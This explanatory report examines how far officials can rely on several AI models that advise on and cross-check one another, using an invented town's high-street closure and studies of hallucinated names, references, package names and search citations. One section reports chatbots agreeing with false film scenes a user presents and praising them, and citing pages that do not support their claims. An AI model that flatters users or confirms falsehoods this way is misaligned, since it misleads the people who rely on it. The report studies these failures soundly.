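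The yes-or-no answers may exaggerate the problem, because a model asked for evidence against a view could reasonably treat the request as an exercise in advocacy. Some models denied that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and defended this by citing curved surfaces, where they don't. But an official who asks three models to "make the case for closing the high street" will probably get three such cases, and their agreement will be no evidence that the street should close. Asking for objections is no more informative, because a model that challenges almost anything on request might not have objected to this plan otherwise.

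The official can easily remedy this failure by asking each model what the council should consider before deciding, without stating a preferred answer.

### Other ways to go wrong

The remaining failures rest mainly on argument, with some indirect evidence.

**Every model may leave out the same consideration.** Suppose each of the three models mentions people on the neighbouring streets in one answer out of four. All three will then omit them 42 per cent of the time if their omissions are independent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and up to 75 per cent of the time if they aren't. The official sees answers that disagree about safety, trade and access, and may assume that nothing else matters. Wright and colleagues found that models asked in English often reflect the English Wikipedia article more than the local one, which makes shared omissions plausible. Asking a model who is missing may help, but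 asking the residents is safer. Adding more advisers isn't a dependable remedy. *The more the merrier?*, a study of people solving complex problems, found that large groups may not be preferable when it is hard to show that an answer is right.

**The official may pick whichever framing suits them.** If each of the three models independently has a 40 per cent chance of framing the question in a way that favours the official's preferred option, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Adding more models raises that chance. Under the third premise, people should choose the framing that matches their values, so picking one isn't always a fault. A fair test is whether the official would still treat shop revenue as decisive if closing the street turned out to raise it. The test is harder to evade if the official writes down their priorities before reading the answers.

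**Two framings may look equally strong when the facts favour one.** Suppose there had been one minor collision at the crossings in ten years, while sixty people depended on driving to the pharmacy. A summary that gave safety and access a paragraph each would mislead. Equal space is reasonable for introducing two concerns, but the official still needs to know how many people each affects and how badly.

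**A synthesiser may remove the difference in framing.** All three models could accept "The council should balance safety, trade and access", but that sentence leaves out the pharmacy. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports that human groups disproportionately neglect facts that only one member knows, and often choose badly when the best option depends on pooling such facts. A model that merges answers may not share this weakness, and the instructions for Microsoft's Council include reporting differences in framing. An official who keeps the original answers can check what the merged one leaves out.

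**A difference in framing may conceal a factual dispute.** Model A may stress safety because it assumes few shoppers drive, and Model B may stress revenue because it assumes most do. The official would then be choosing between safety and revenue when a survey of shoppers could settle much of the matter. To check for this, the official can start new conversations, give both models the same figure for the share of shoppers who drive, and see whether their answers still stress different things.

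### The high street, worked through

An official can guard against most of these failures in five steps. No experiment described here tested the whole procedure, and some steps have more support than others:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ask each model separately, in neutral words | Experiments on AI models, which show that wording and pressure can change their answers |
| List the claims that the answers share | Argument |
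| Turn each framing into the question it asks | Mostly argument, though the gambling experiment shows that putting separate choices together can reveal a better option |
| Find what evidence would change the choice | Experiments on people who considered the opposite, but not with AI framings |
| Name who is missing | Argument, with indirect support from research on neglected facts in groups |

Asking separately isn't always the best way to solve a problem. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared people working alone with people who each built on the previous person's solution, and found that the better method depended on how skilled the people were and how complex the problem was. For the official, the main benefit of asking separately is that Model C answers without being influenced by Model A's answer.

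All the figures below are invented, like the town.

The models' disagreement helps the official, who starts out in favour of a full closure. The official asks each model, in a new conversation, what the council should consider before deciding. Model A again recommends a full closure, Model B a weekend closure and Model C a closure with permits.

All three answers give the same traffic count and assume that shoppers can use the car park behind the shops. The official checks the count against the traffic survey and visits the car park, which turns out to have plenty of room. The framings then become three questions:

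- How many injuries would the closure prevent?
- How many customers would the shops lose?
- Who could no longer reach the pharmacy?

Before looking anything up, the official notes that Model B's plan would be favoured if most collisions happened at weekends, and that a very large number of permits would count against Model C's. Police records list 14 collisions with injuries at the two crossings in five years, 11 of them on weekdays, so a weekend closure could have prevented at most three. A survey finds that 18 per cent of shoppers come by car. The pharmacist counts about 60 customers who need to be driven to the door. Together they make roughly 40 trips a day, which is less than half of one per cent of the 9,000 vehicles.

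Closing the street except to permit holders would therefore remove nearly as much traffic as a full closure, and those customers could still get their medicine. As with the gambles, the better option becomes fairly obvious once the official considers the two concerns together.

The official then notices that none of the three framings started from the people who live on the neighbouring streets, one of which has a primary school. By the models' estimates, 40 to 65 per cent of the traffic would move elsewhere, adding 3,600 to 5,850 vehicles a day to those streets, and some of the collisions could move there too. After meeting the residents, the official recommends a six-month trial with permits. The council will count traffic and collisions across the whole area, and will end the trial if the school's street gets more than 2,000 extra vehicles a day.

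The official had not thought of the permits until the models' answers disagreed. A single model might also have mentioned them if asked who would lose out, but the official would have had to think of that question. The official thought of the residents of the neighbouring streets only by looking beyond the three answers.

**A disagreement that misleads.** Another official in the same town, with the same facts, would rather change as little as possible. This official uses a product that merges the models' answers and reads only the merged text, which describes a trade-off between road safety and local business and presents the weekend closure as a compromise. The official cares about local business, is pleased to have considered both sides, and recommends the compromise.

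Model B's full answer assumed that 60 per cent of shoppers come by car and that half of those would go elsewhere, so the shops would lose 30 per cent of their customers. With the survey's figure of 18 per cent, the loss would be 9 per cent. Model A had assumed about a fifth, so much of the apparent conflict between safety and trade was a disagreement about how many shoppers drive. The compromise also leaves the street open on the days when 11 of the 14 collisions happened, and the merged text doesn't mention the pharmacy or the permits.

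If this official had read only Model A's answer, they would have found it harder to justify their wish to change little, but the second framing gave them a respectable reason. A 9 per cent loss could still close a struggling shop, so an official who knew the real figure might reasonably choose the weekend plan anyway. But if the official had first written down how large a loss would justify leaving the street open on weekdays, they would have needed to find out how many shoppers drive.

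## Why do wrong names and figures survive a check by another model?

Suppose an official asks Model A to check Model B's full answer about the high street. Model A may well flag the assumption that 60 per cent of shoppers come by car, because it can reason about how people reach the shops in a small town. Model B also names Harold Pym as the engineer of the 1987 one-way scheme, when it was Joan Ellery. Model A is less likely to catch this error, because nothing else in the answer conflicts with "Pym" and reasoning about traffic can't supply the right name.

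### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such details arbitrary facts. A model can learn to spell a word it has rarely encountered, because spelling has patterns, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

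The argument depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, somebody else's appears once, in an obituary, and many people's never appear. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing. The share of a sample made up of things that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and with 365 dates to choose from it will nearly always be wrong.

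Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability:

share of wrong answers ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 0.2 and there are 100 million examples, the model's error rate will be at least 18 per cent minus δ.

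The theorem covers only a model that has just learned to continue text. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for errors about things that usually appear more than once in training, such as books and articles, yet models are notorious for inventing them. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. So the theory explains well why a model can't work out an engineer's name, but it predicts poorly how often a leading model will invent one.

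A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining to answer, so a model that is 10 per cent sure of a date gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. They propose telling models to answer only if they are, say, more than 90 per cent sure, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. The same guess would then lose eight points on average.

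Two models trained on much the same text will lack many of the same facts, but comparing them can still be useful. Suppose both have learned the same 80 per cent of a set of birthdays and guess the rest at random. They are wrong on almost exactly the same questions, so their error correlation is close to 1, but their guesses match only once in 365 times. Only about 0.07 per cent of the dates they agree on are therefore wrong. Real guesses probably match more often, because common surnames and round numbers are likelier guesses. Still, when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, the models gave three different wrong titles and three different wrong years.

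Anyone comparing those three answers would have noticed the problem at once. A model that reviewed only ChatGPT's answer would have had no other title to compare with the one ChatGPT gave. In the high street example, only Model B named an engineer, so the official would have to ask the other models directly who designed the 1987 scheme.

### What a reviewing model has to go on

A wrong surname fits the grammar and tone of a sentence as well as the right one. The perplexity measure that flagged "1942" as a wrong year in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* works when the answer is little more than the year. But perplexity is an average, so one wrong detail raises it less in a longer text. Suppose the second model gives each of the 30 pieces of a sentence a probability of 0.5. If one piece is replaced by a wrong digit with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises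 only from 2 to 2.28. In a passage of 300 pieces, it rises to 2.03. Looking for the most surprising piece would help, but an obscure surname can be surprising even when it is right.

Measures that compare the meaning of whole answers should have the same weakness, since two reports that differ by one digit are about the same things. Simpler measures of word overlap have a similar problem. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and used a program to look for each one in three scholarly databases. The program gave up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted 80 or more as a confirmed match. By that formula, a reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes. A ten-word title with one word changed scores 89 if the rest is right.

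Checking from memory is also difficult because the checking model learned from much the same text as the model that wrote the draft. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve models, without access to search, on whether 1,119 references were genuine. More than half were false. The models caught between 48 and 92 per cent of the false references, but they also flagged between 5 and 70 per cent of the real ones. Each model gave a definite verdict on at least 97 per cent of the references, although it could answer "uncertain".

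Most of the models easily spotted crude faults, such as a conference that doesn't exist. The hardest cases for almost all of them were real papers listed with another paper's authors, and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Expert reviewers miss fabricated references too. Kim and colleagues mention that the company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025.

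The false alarms suggest that models often judge a reference by whether it is familiar. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the real papers in the main test, mostly from 2021 to 2023, but 76 per cent of real papers from 2024 and 2025, after its training data ended. Two newer Claude models showed almost no such increase. A checker that relies on familiarity will let a wrong name through if it resembles text that was common in its training data, and will also flag correct names that are obscure.

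### When the checker has read the draft

How a claim is presented to the checker also matters. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025), five models each wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. All five then judged all the statements without being told which were meant to be true. When one model judged another's statements, its verdicts matched the writer's true-or-false labels 84 to 97 per cent of the time. The models could answer "I don't know", but judging by the published scores, they did so for only 0.1 to 5 per cent of statements.

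Those match rates are encouraging but limited evidence for cross-checking, because nobody systematically compared the labels with the films and books. If two models made the same mistake about a plot, the test would count it as a success. Many of the false statements also changed the story in obvious ways. One had the Joker join forces with Bane in *The Dark Knight Rises*, which is easier to reject than a wrong surname for a minor character. The models agreed with one another most about Hollywood films and least about Bollywood ones, which is consistent with their being more reliable on subjects their training text covers heavily.

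The researchers then had a simulated user present each model's own false statements as favourite scenes. DeepSeek went along with 65 per cent of them and Gemini with 59 per cent, often praising the choice. GPT-5 went along with 13 per cent and Grok 4 with 11 per cent, while Claude Opus 4 rarely went along with any. The models had correctly rejected most of the scenes they accepted here when asked about them neutrally. So a model can have the information to catch an error and still fail to use it when someone presents the error as fact.

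A model that reviews a draft is in a similar position, but a request to find mistakes is very different from an enthusiastic film fan's remark, so the evidence that drafts anchor their reviewers is indirect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) adds more indirect evidence by showing that attaching a reference to a claim changed how models judged it. All seven models made the most errors when a true claim came with a made-up reference. In other comparisons, the effect went in opposite directions for different model families, as though some treated a reference as a reason to believe the claim and others as a reason to check it more closely. A polished draft full of references may therefore get a different review from the same claims in a bare list.

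To avoid anchoring the second model, the official can ask "Who was the engineer?" instead of "Was Harold Pym the engineer?", which encourages a yes. The model then has to produce a name itself, and the official can compare that name with the first.

### Invented details and repeated mistakes

Asking separately exposes Pym only if the second model doesn't also answer "Pym". Whether it does depends on where the error came from.

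If Model B invented the name, another model's answer will probably be Ellery, a different invented name or "I don't know". But suppose a local newspaper printed "Harold Pym" by mistake in 1990 and a dozen web pages copied it. All three models may then have learned the same wrong name, and their agreement would seem to confirm it. The same could happen if there were a famous bridge designer called John Ellery. Models trained on a great deal of text about John and almost none about Joan might all credit him with the scheme. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training text, although later training removes some common misconceptions.

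Software packages provide a good test of how often models invent the same thing. Programmers download these ready-made pieces of code by name from a public registry, so researchers can look up whether a name exists. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones invent far fewer packages.

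Of the distinct invented names, 81 per cent were each produced by only one model. But when the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, the same name came back in all ten reruns for 43 per cent of the prompts and in none for 39 per cent. Asking the same model again would have made those repeated names look reliable, whereas a separately trained model would usually have given a different name.

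However, each name counts only once towards the 81 per cent, no matter how often the models gave it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of their package mentions were invented. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 (less than 5 per cent) came from all five models, but those 104 made up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42 per cent). The few invented names that models share are therefore the ones a programmer is most likely to come across.

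Each model answered about 40,000 prompts, and a name counted as shared even if the models gave it in reply to different prompts. A programmer therefore can't read the 42 per cent as the chance that a second model will repeat the first one's mistake.

The shared names were mostly altered versions of real ones. More than half of the 104 differed by a single character from the name of an existing package, and these accounted for 58 per cent of the shared mentions. Others applied a naming convention too broadly. For example, the main package of Ember, a toolkit for building websites, includes modules with names such as "@ember/service", but all five models generated instructions to install such modules separately. Churilov suggests that several companies' models learned the same wrong name from tutorials that used informal names. If so, further training by one company would not remove it from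 the other companies' models.

An earlier version of Churilov's list had 127 shared names. Churilov removed many of them after checking the live registries, and 26 turned out to be correct code that the first check had misread. Bradley found a similar problem with faulty answer keys.

Finding a name in the registry doesn't prove the model was right, either, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that a model invented. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names appeared in the registry, at least one of them with malware.

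Spracklen and colleagues also asked four of their models whether individual package names were valid. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.91 out of 1 on names that other models had given and 0.89 on its own. GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 on other models' names and 0.82 on its own. Other models therefore had no consistent advantage in reviewing names over the model that had made the mistake. Asking about one name at a time, with no fluent draft around it, probably helped.

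### Invented references

A reference is also more likely to be real when more than one model gives it. When only one of Naser's ten models gave a title, it matched a real work 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for two models and 95.6 per cent for three or more. But repeating the question to one model worked about as well. Titles that the model gave once in three attempts were real 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those it gave at least twice. A model's invented references, unlike invented package names, apparently vary a good deal from one attempt to the next.

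Models agree on a title partly because the work is well known. Most of the real works that the models listed had hundreds of citations or more, while a typical paper in the same fields has 50 to 100. Several models will suggest a classic, but perhaps only one will suggest a sound, little-known paper. Someone who keeps only the titles that two models agree on will discard some good references, and about one in eight of the titles kept will still not match a real work.

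Two models can also agree that a paper exists while one of them names the wrong authors, so their agreement is little evidence that the listed authors are correct. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

Most of Naser's unconfirmed references resembled real works. The program classed 58 per cent as probably real works that had narrowly missed the threshold and 31 per cent as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6 per cent resembled no known work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Ansari in which 66 of 100 false references in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 were complete fabrications. The samples may explain much of the gap, because Ansari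 started from references already identified as false, while Naser counted everything that a program failed to confirm. In a small follow-up check, 8 of 75 references that Naser's program had rejected turned out to be real.

Asking for further details can help expose a complete fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which models gave inconsistent lists of authors for references they had invented, but accurate ones for real papers. The official could check Harold Pym's existence in the same way, by asking several times, in new conversations, what else he designed and where he worked. If the answers keep changing, he is probably invented, but if they stay the same, he may be a real engineer who had nothing to do with the scheme.

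An invented reference can also become a mistake that models repeat. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references and finds signs that some have entered Google Scholar, where other authors may copy them. Future models could then learn the same false reference from many sources. The biomedical test found little sign of this so far, since the references its models invented rarely reproduced any part of the fabrications already in the literature.

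### Forty names and figures

Small error rates add up in a long report. If a report contains 40 names, dates and figures, and each is 98 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent. If they cluster, more reports will be free of errors, and the others will have more errors each.

If a second model catches 70 per cent of the errors, and the writer corrects those without introducing new ones, each item's probability of being wrong falls to 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006. The chance of an error-free report then rises to 0.994⁴⁰, or 79 per cent.

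That catch rate can't hold for errors that the second model shares. If it misses all of those and still catches 70 per cent of the rest, the benefit shrinks quickly:

| Share of errors common to both models | Errors caught | Chance that the report is free of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 79% |
| A quarter | 52.5% | 68% |
| Half | 35% | 59% |
| Three quarters | 17.5% | 51% |
| All | 0% | 45% |

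Adding models helps much less when they share errors. If no errors are shared and a third model catches 70 per cent of what the second missed, the chance of an error-free report reaches 93 per cent. If half of the errors are common to every model, a third model raises that chance only from 59 to 65 per cent, and adding more can't raise it above 67 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The results from HALLMARK give a rough idea of how many to expect, if the models judge the 40 items as they judged references and the writer looks up everything they flag:

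| Checking model | False references caught | Real references flagged | Items to look up out of 40 | Chance of an error-free report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 2 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 10 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 7 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 28 | 93% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, six of the seven flagged items would already be correct, so looking them up is much safer than accepting the model's corrections. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the writer might as well look up all 40.

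The last column is probably too optimistic. Kim and colleagues made most of their false references by altering real records, and many had crude faults that rarely appear in a fluent report. Few of the errors came from models, so the test includes hardly any of the mistakes that models share. The false alarm rates are also rough, since rewording the request changed them by 10 to 37 percentage points. Newer models may well be better checkers, but they may not flag a wrong name that is common in their training text, and the writer will then have no reason to look it up.

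## Does giving the models sources solve the problem?

An official who wants to know who designed the 1987 one-way scheme can paste the council's minutes into a conversation and ask Model A to answer from them. Many chatbots do this kind of retrieval automatically by searching the web before they answer. The official can then open the source document and check whether it supports the claim, even if the model never learned the engineer's name in training.

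Search helps a great deal with questions that a model's training can't answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about news that the BBC had published the same day in six languages. On questions from the United States and Canada service, the chatbots were 89 to 97 per cent accurate with web search and 51 to 61 per cent accurate without it. The options made the questions easier, though. When the researchers removed them from one day's questions, average accuracy across the services fell from 87 to about 70 per cent.

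### The wrong document, or the right one misread

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant page | 38.8% |
| The chatbot answered from a different source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
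| It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Three AI models sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them, so the smaller shares are rough. But finding the right page was clearly a much bigger problem than reading it. The last four rows add up to 166 errors in 12,600 answers, or 1.3 per cent.

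In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, one chatbot answered 10 per cent after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12. The researchers counted this as an error because the question came from the BBC article, but the industry site may have been right. Some of the 32.7 per cent are therefore disagreements between sources. Someone who needs the figure has to find out why the two pages differ. They may count different years or different kinds of sailor.

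Limiting a chatbot to trusted pages removes some bad sources but can leave it without an answer. ChatEurope (2026), a news project whose chatbot answers only from its media partners' articles, reports that this works as long as the articles contain what the user asked for. When users ask general questions, the chatbot is more likely to draw on articles from the wrong period. The team also replaced its first model, the fastest available, because that model's answers left out details in the articles.

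A false detail in the question can mislead the search as well. Suzgun and colleagues altered single details of real news stories, for example by crediting the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Four leading chatbots answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. On questions containing the altered details, Grok 4 was right 70 per cent of the time and GPT-5 only 19 per cent. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, "When did Harold Pym design the one-way scheme?" is a risky question even for a chatbot that can search, because it assumes that Pym designed the scheme.

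### Citations that don't contain the claim

A link beside a chatbot's sentence doesn't show that the linked page supports it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how far such links can be trusted, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and their journalists then assessed 2,709 answers.

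They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common: 31 per cent of answers had significant sourcing problems, such as missing links or links to pages that did not support the claim. Journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, called some of these "ceremonial citations". Twenty per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. It had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 34 per cent. The journalists asked every assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suspects this instruction caused some of the false credits. The four assistants had similar rates of inaccuracy, however, from 18 to 22 per cent.

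Direct quotations were also sometimes wrong. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with it. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a remark to President Zelensky that one of his ministers had made, although the page it cited named the minister correctly.

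The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The first test used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), a report on an EBU event in July, still cited the 45 per cent figure. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research body repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026. Later studies used different questions and standards, so their results can't show a trend, but they found the same kinds of fault.

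Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники* describes a test that put 100 questions on contested political topics to the paid versions of four chatbots. Of the 419 links in the answers, 46 per cent led to real pages that supported the claim. Another 104 led to pages that did not exist. The remaining links, about 120, apparently led to real pages that did not support the claim.

The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* also reports that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

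### Pages that have gone out of date

A page can fully support a claim and still be out of date. In the EBU test, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope in late May 2025, about a month after his death, although Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

To see how chatbots' answers change over time, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented old information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

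TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives examples from an accuracy test of five chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly answered 2025 on some days, the year of the women's European title, but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 for a weekly asylum payment that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

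A cross-check can easily miss these errors. If two chatbots find last year's page, they will agree on last year's figure, and asking again soon afterward may well produce the same answer. The date on the page is a better guide to whether the figure is current than the number of chatbots that repeat it.

### Several models reading the same mistaken page

Retrieval can also make models less independent. If three models find the 1990 newspaper article with the wrong name for the engineer, they will all answer "Pym" and cite the article, whereas without it each would have invented a different name. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found that models from three companies agreed almost completely and were nearly always wrong when given the same false documents.

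It is less clear how often ordinary searches lead several chatbots to the same page. The think tank IPPR collected more than 2,500 links from four AI search tools in late 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that an average of 34 per cent of each tool's links to news outlets went to a single outlet, and that ChatGPT and Gemini both linked to the Guardian most among news outlets. But Suzgun and colleagues found large differences between chatbots. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. This is probably in part because some companies respect the BBC's ban on automated copying and others don't.

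Even so, chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers to the Hindi questions. Different links can also lead back to one origin, for example if a dozen websites had copied the 1990 article. An official comparing two sourced answers should therefore compare the sources too. Two chatbots that both cite the newspaper count as one piece of evidence about the engineer, and it is weaker than the minutes.

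### Do more reviewers or larger models help?

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested what extra computation adds when a model already has the right passages. The test used 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, every model received the same passages, usually eight, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims. The models could not search, and had to answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was not enough to decide.

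One option was a single judge, one model answering once. Another was a vote among five answers from the same judge, with the passages in a different order each time. The most elaborate option used several reviewing roles. Two of them proposed quotations for or against the claim, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in the passages. An auditor then judged what each quotation established, without being told which side had proposed it or why. A fixed rule determined the verdict from the accepted quotations, or gave no verdict if the auditor had accepted none.

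| Arrangement | Right, out of 300 | Firm verdicts | Wrong firm verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge (9 billion weights) | 186 | 203 | 50 |
| Small judge, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 49 |
| Small model in every reviewing role | 164 | 166 | 36 |
| Larger judge from the same family (27 billion) | 156 | 146 | 28 |
| Judge from another company (31 billion) | 157 | 159 | 38 |

A firm verdict is any answer other than "not enough". The first column also counts the claims on which "not enough" was the right answer.

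Voting added 3.3 percentage points but took about five times the computation. On their own, the reviewing roles did worse than the single judge because they gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. Using their verdict where they reached one, and the small judge's verdict everywhere else, raised the total to 195. That was about the same as voting and took a similar amount of computation.

The larger judges scored ten points lower because they more often declined to decide. The 27-billion-weight judge gave 28 wrong firm verdicts, compared with 50 from the small one. A wrong "supported" may lead somebody reviewing a report to stop checking, which is worse than spending a few minutes with the source after an unnecessary "not enough".

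One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the fact-checkers' verdict. Both larger judges in the table answered "not enough" because the names were missing, and each lost a point, although their answer is more useful to someone auditing names.

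Choosing an auditor from a different company than the judge's did not make the two models' errors more independent. Even with the same documents to read, the two larger judges in the table, from Alibaba and Google, gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

The researchers also removed the fact-checkers' evidence, leaving only the passages about other claims. The small judge still gave a firm verdict on 43 claims and the larger Alibaba judge on 21. Most of those verdicts were right, so the models may have used their memory, or some of the passages may have been relevant. Either way, a model's verdict of "supported" doesn't prove that the document supports the claim. The official should ask the model for the exact sentence that supports the claim and read it.

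These models were small and compressed, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the judge's instructions using the smallest one. The leading models of December 2026 would probably score higher. The study is stronger evidence for comparing extra reviewers with a plain vote of the same cost than for the claim that large models check documents badly.

### An audit of names and figures

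A person who relies on a sourced answer can check it by listing every name, figure, date, quotation and reference, then comparing each with its original source. At three minutes an item, checking forty items takes two hours, so it makes sense to start with those that could change the decision. Few readers do this. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 per cent of people in a 2026 survey of 27 countries and territories always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources.

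Here is the audit for part of Model B's answer about the high street. The town is still invented, and so is the trader's quotation:

| Item in the answer | Source to open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 vehicles a day | Traffic survey | Correct |
| Harold Pym designed the 1987 scheme | Council minutes | It was Joan Ellery |
| 60 per cent of shoppers come by car | Survey of shoppers | 18 per cent |
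| The shops would lose 30 per cent of their customers | Recalculate: half of 18 per cent | 9 per cent |
| A trader called the closure "a death sentence" | Newspaper interview | The trader said "a worry" |

A model can draft the list of items, since this is mostly copying. ChatEurope's first model left out details, so the official should read the answer once against the list. A text search for digits and quotation marks will find most of the figures and quotations the model missed, but not names.

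A model can suggest a source and the likely passage, but a person should open the page for each item, because a quarter of the links in the study of contested topics were broken. The person should also check the date and look for the original document the page relies on, such as the traffic survey behind a news story.

Models are better at finding a passage than at judging what it proves. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) reports that the leading models in the UNESCO and University College London study of climate answers generally scored about 90 per cent on tests that included questions about extracts from scientific papers. The best scored only about 70 per cent when deciding whether scientific evidence supported or refuted a claim.

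A browser's find function checks quotations word for word more reliably than a model does, provided the wording and punctuation match exactly. A person then has to read the sentences around the quotation. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. With the real evidence removed, the small model's reviewing roles refuted the claim by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but the passage had nothing to do with animals.

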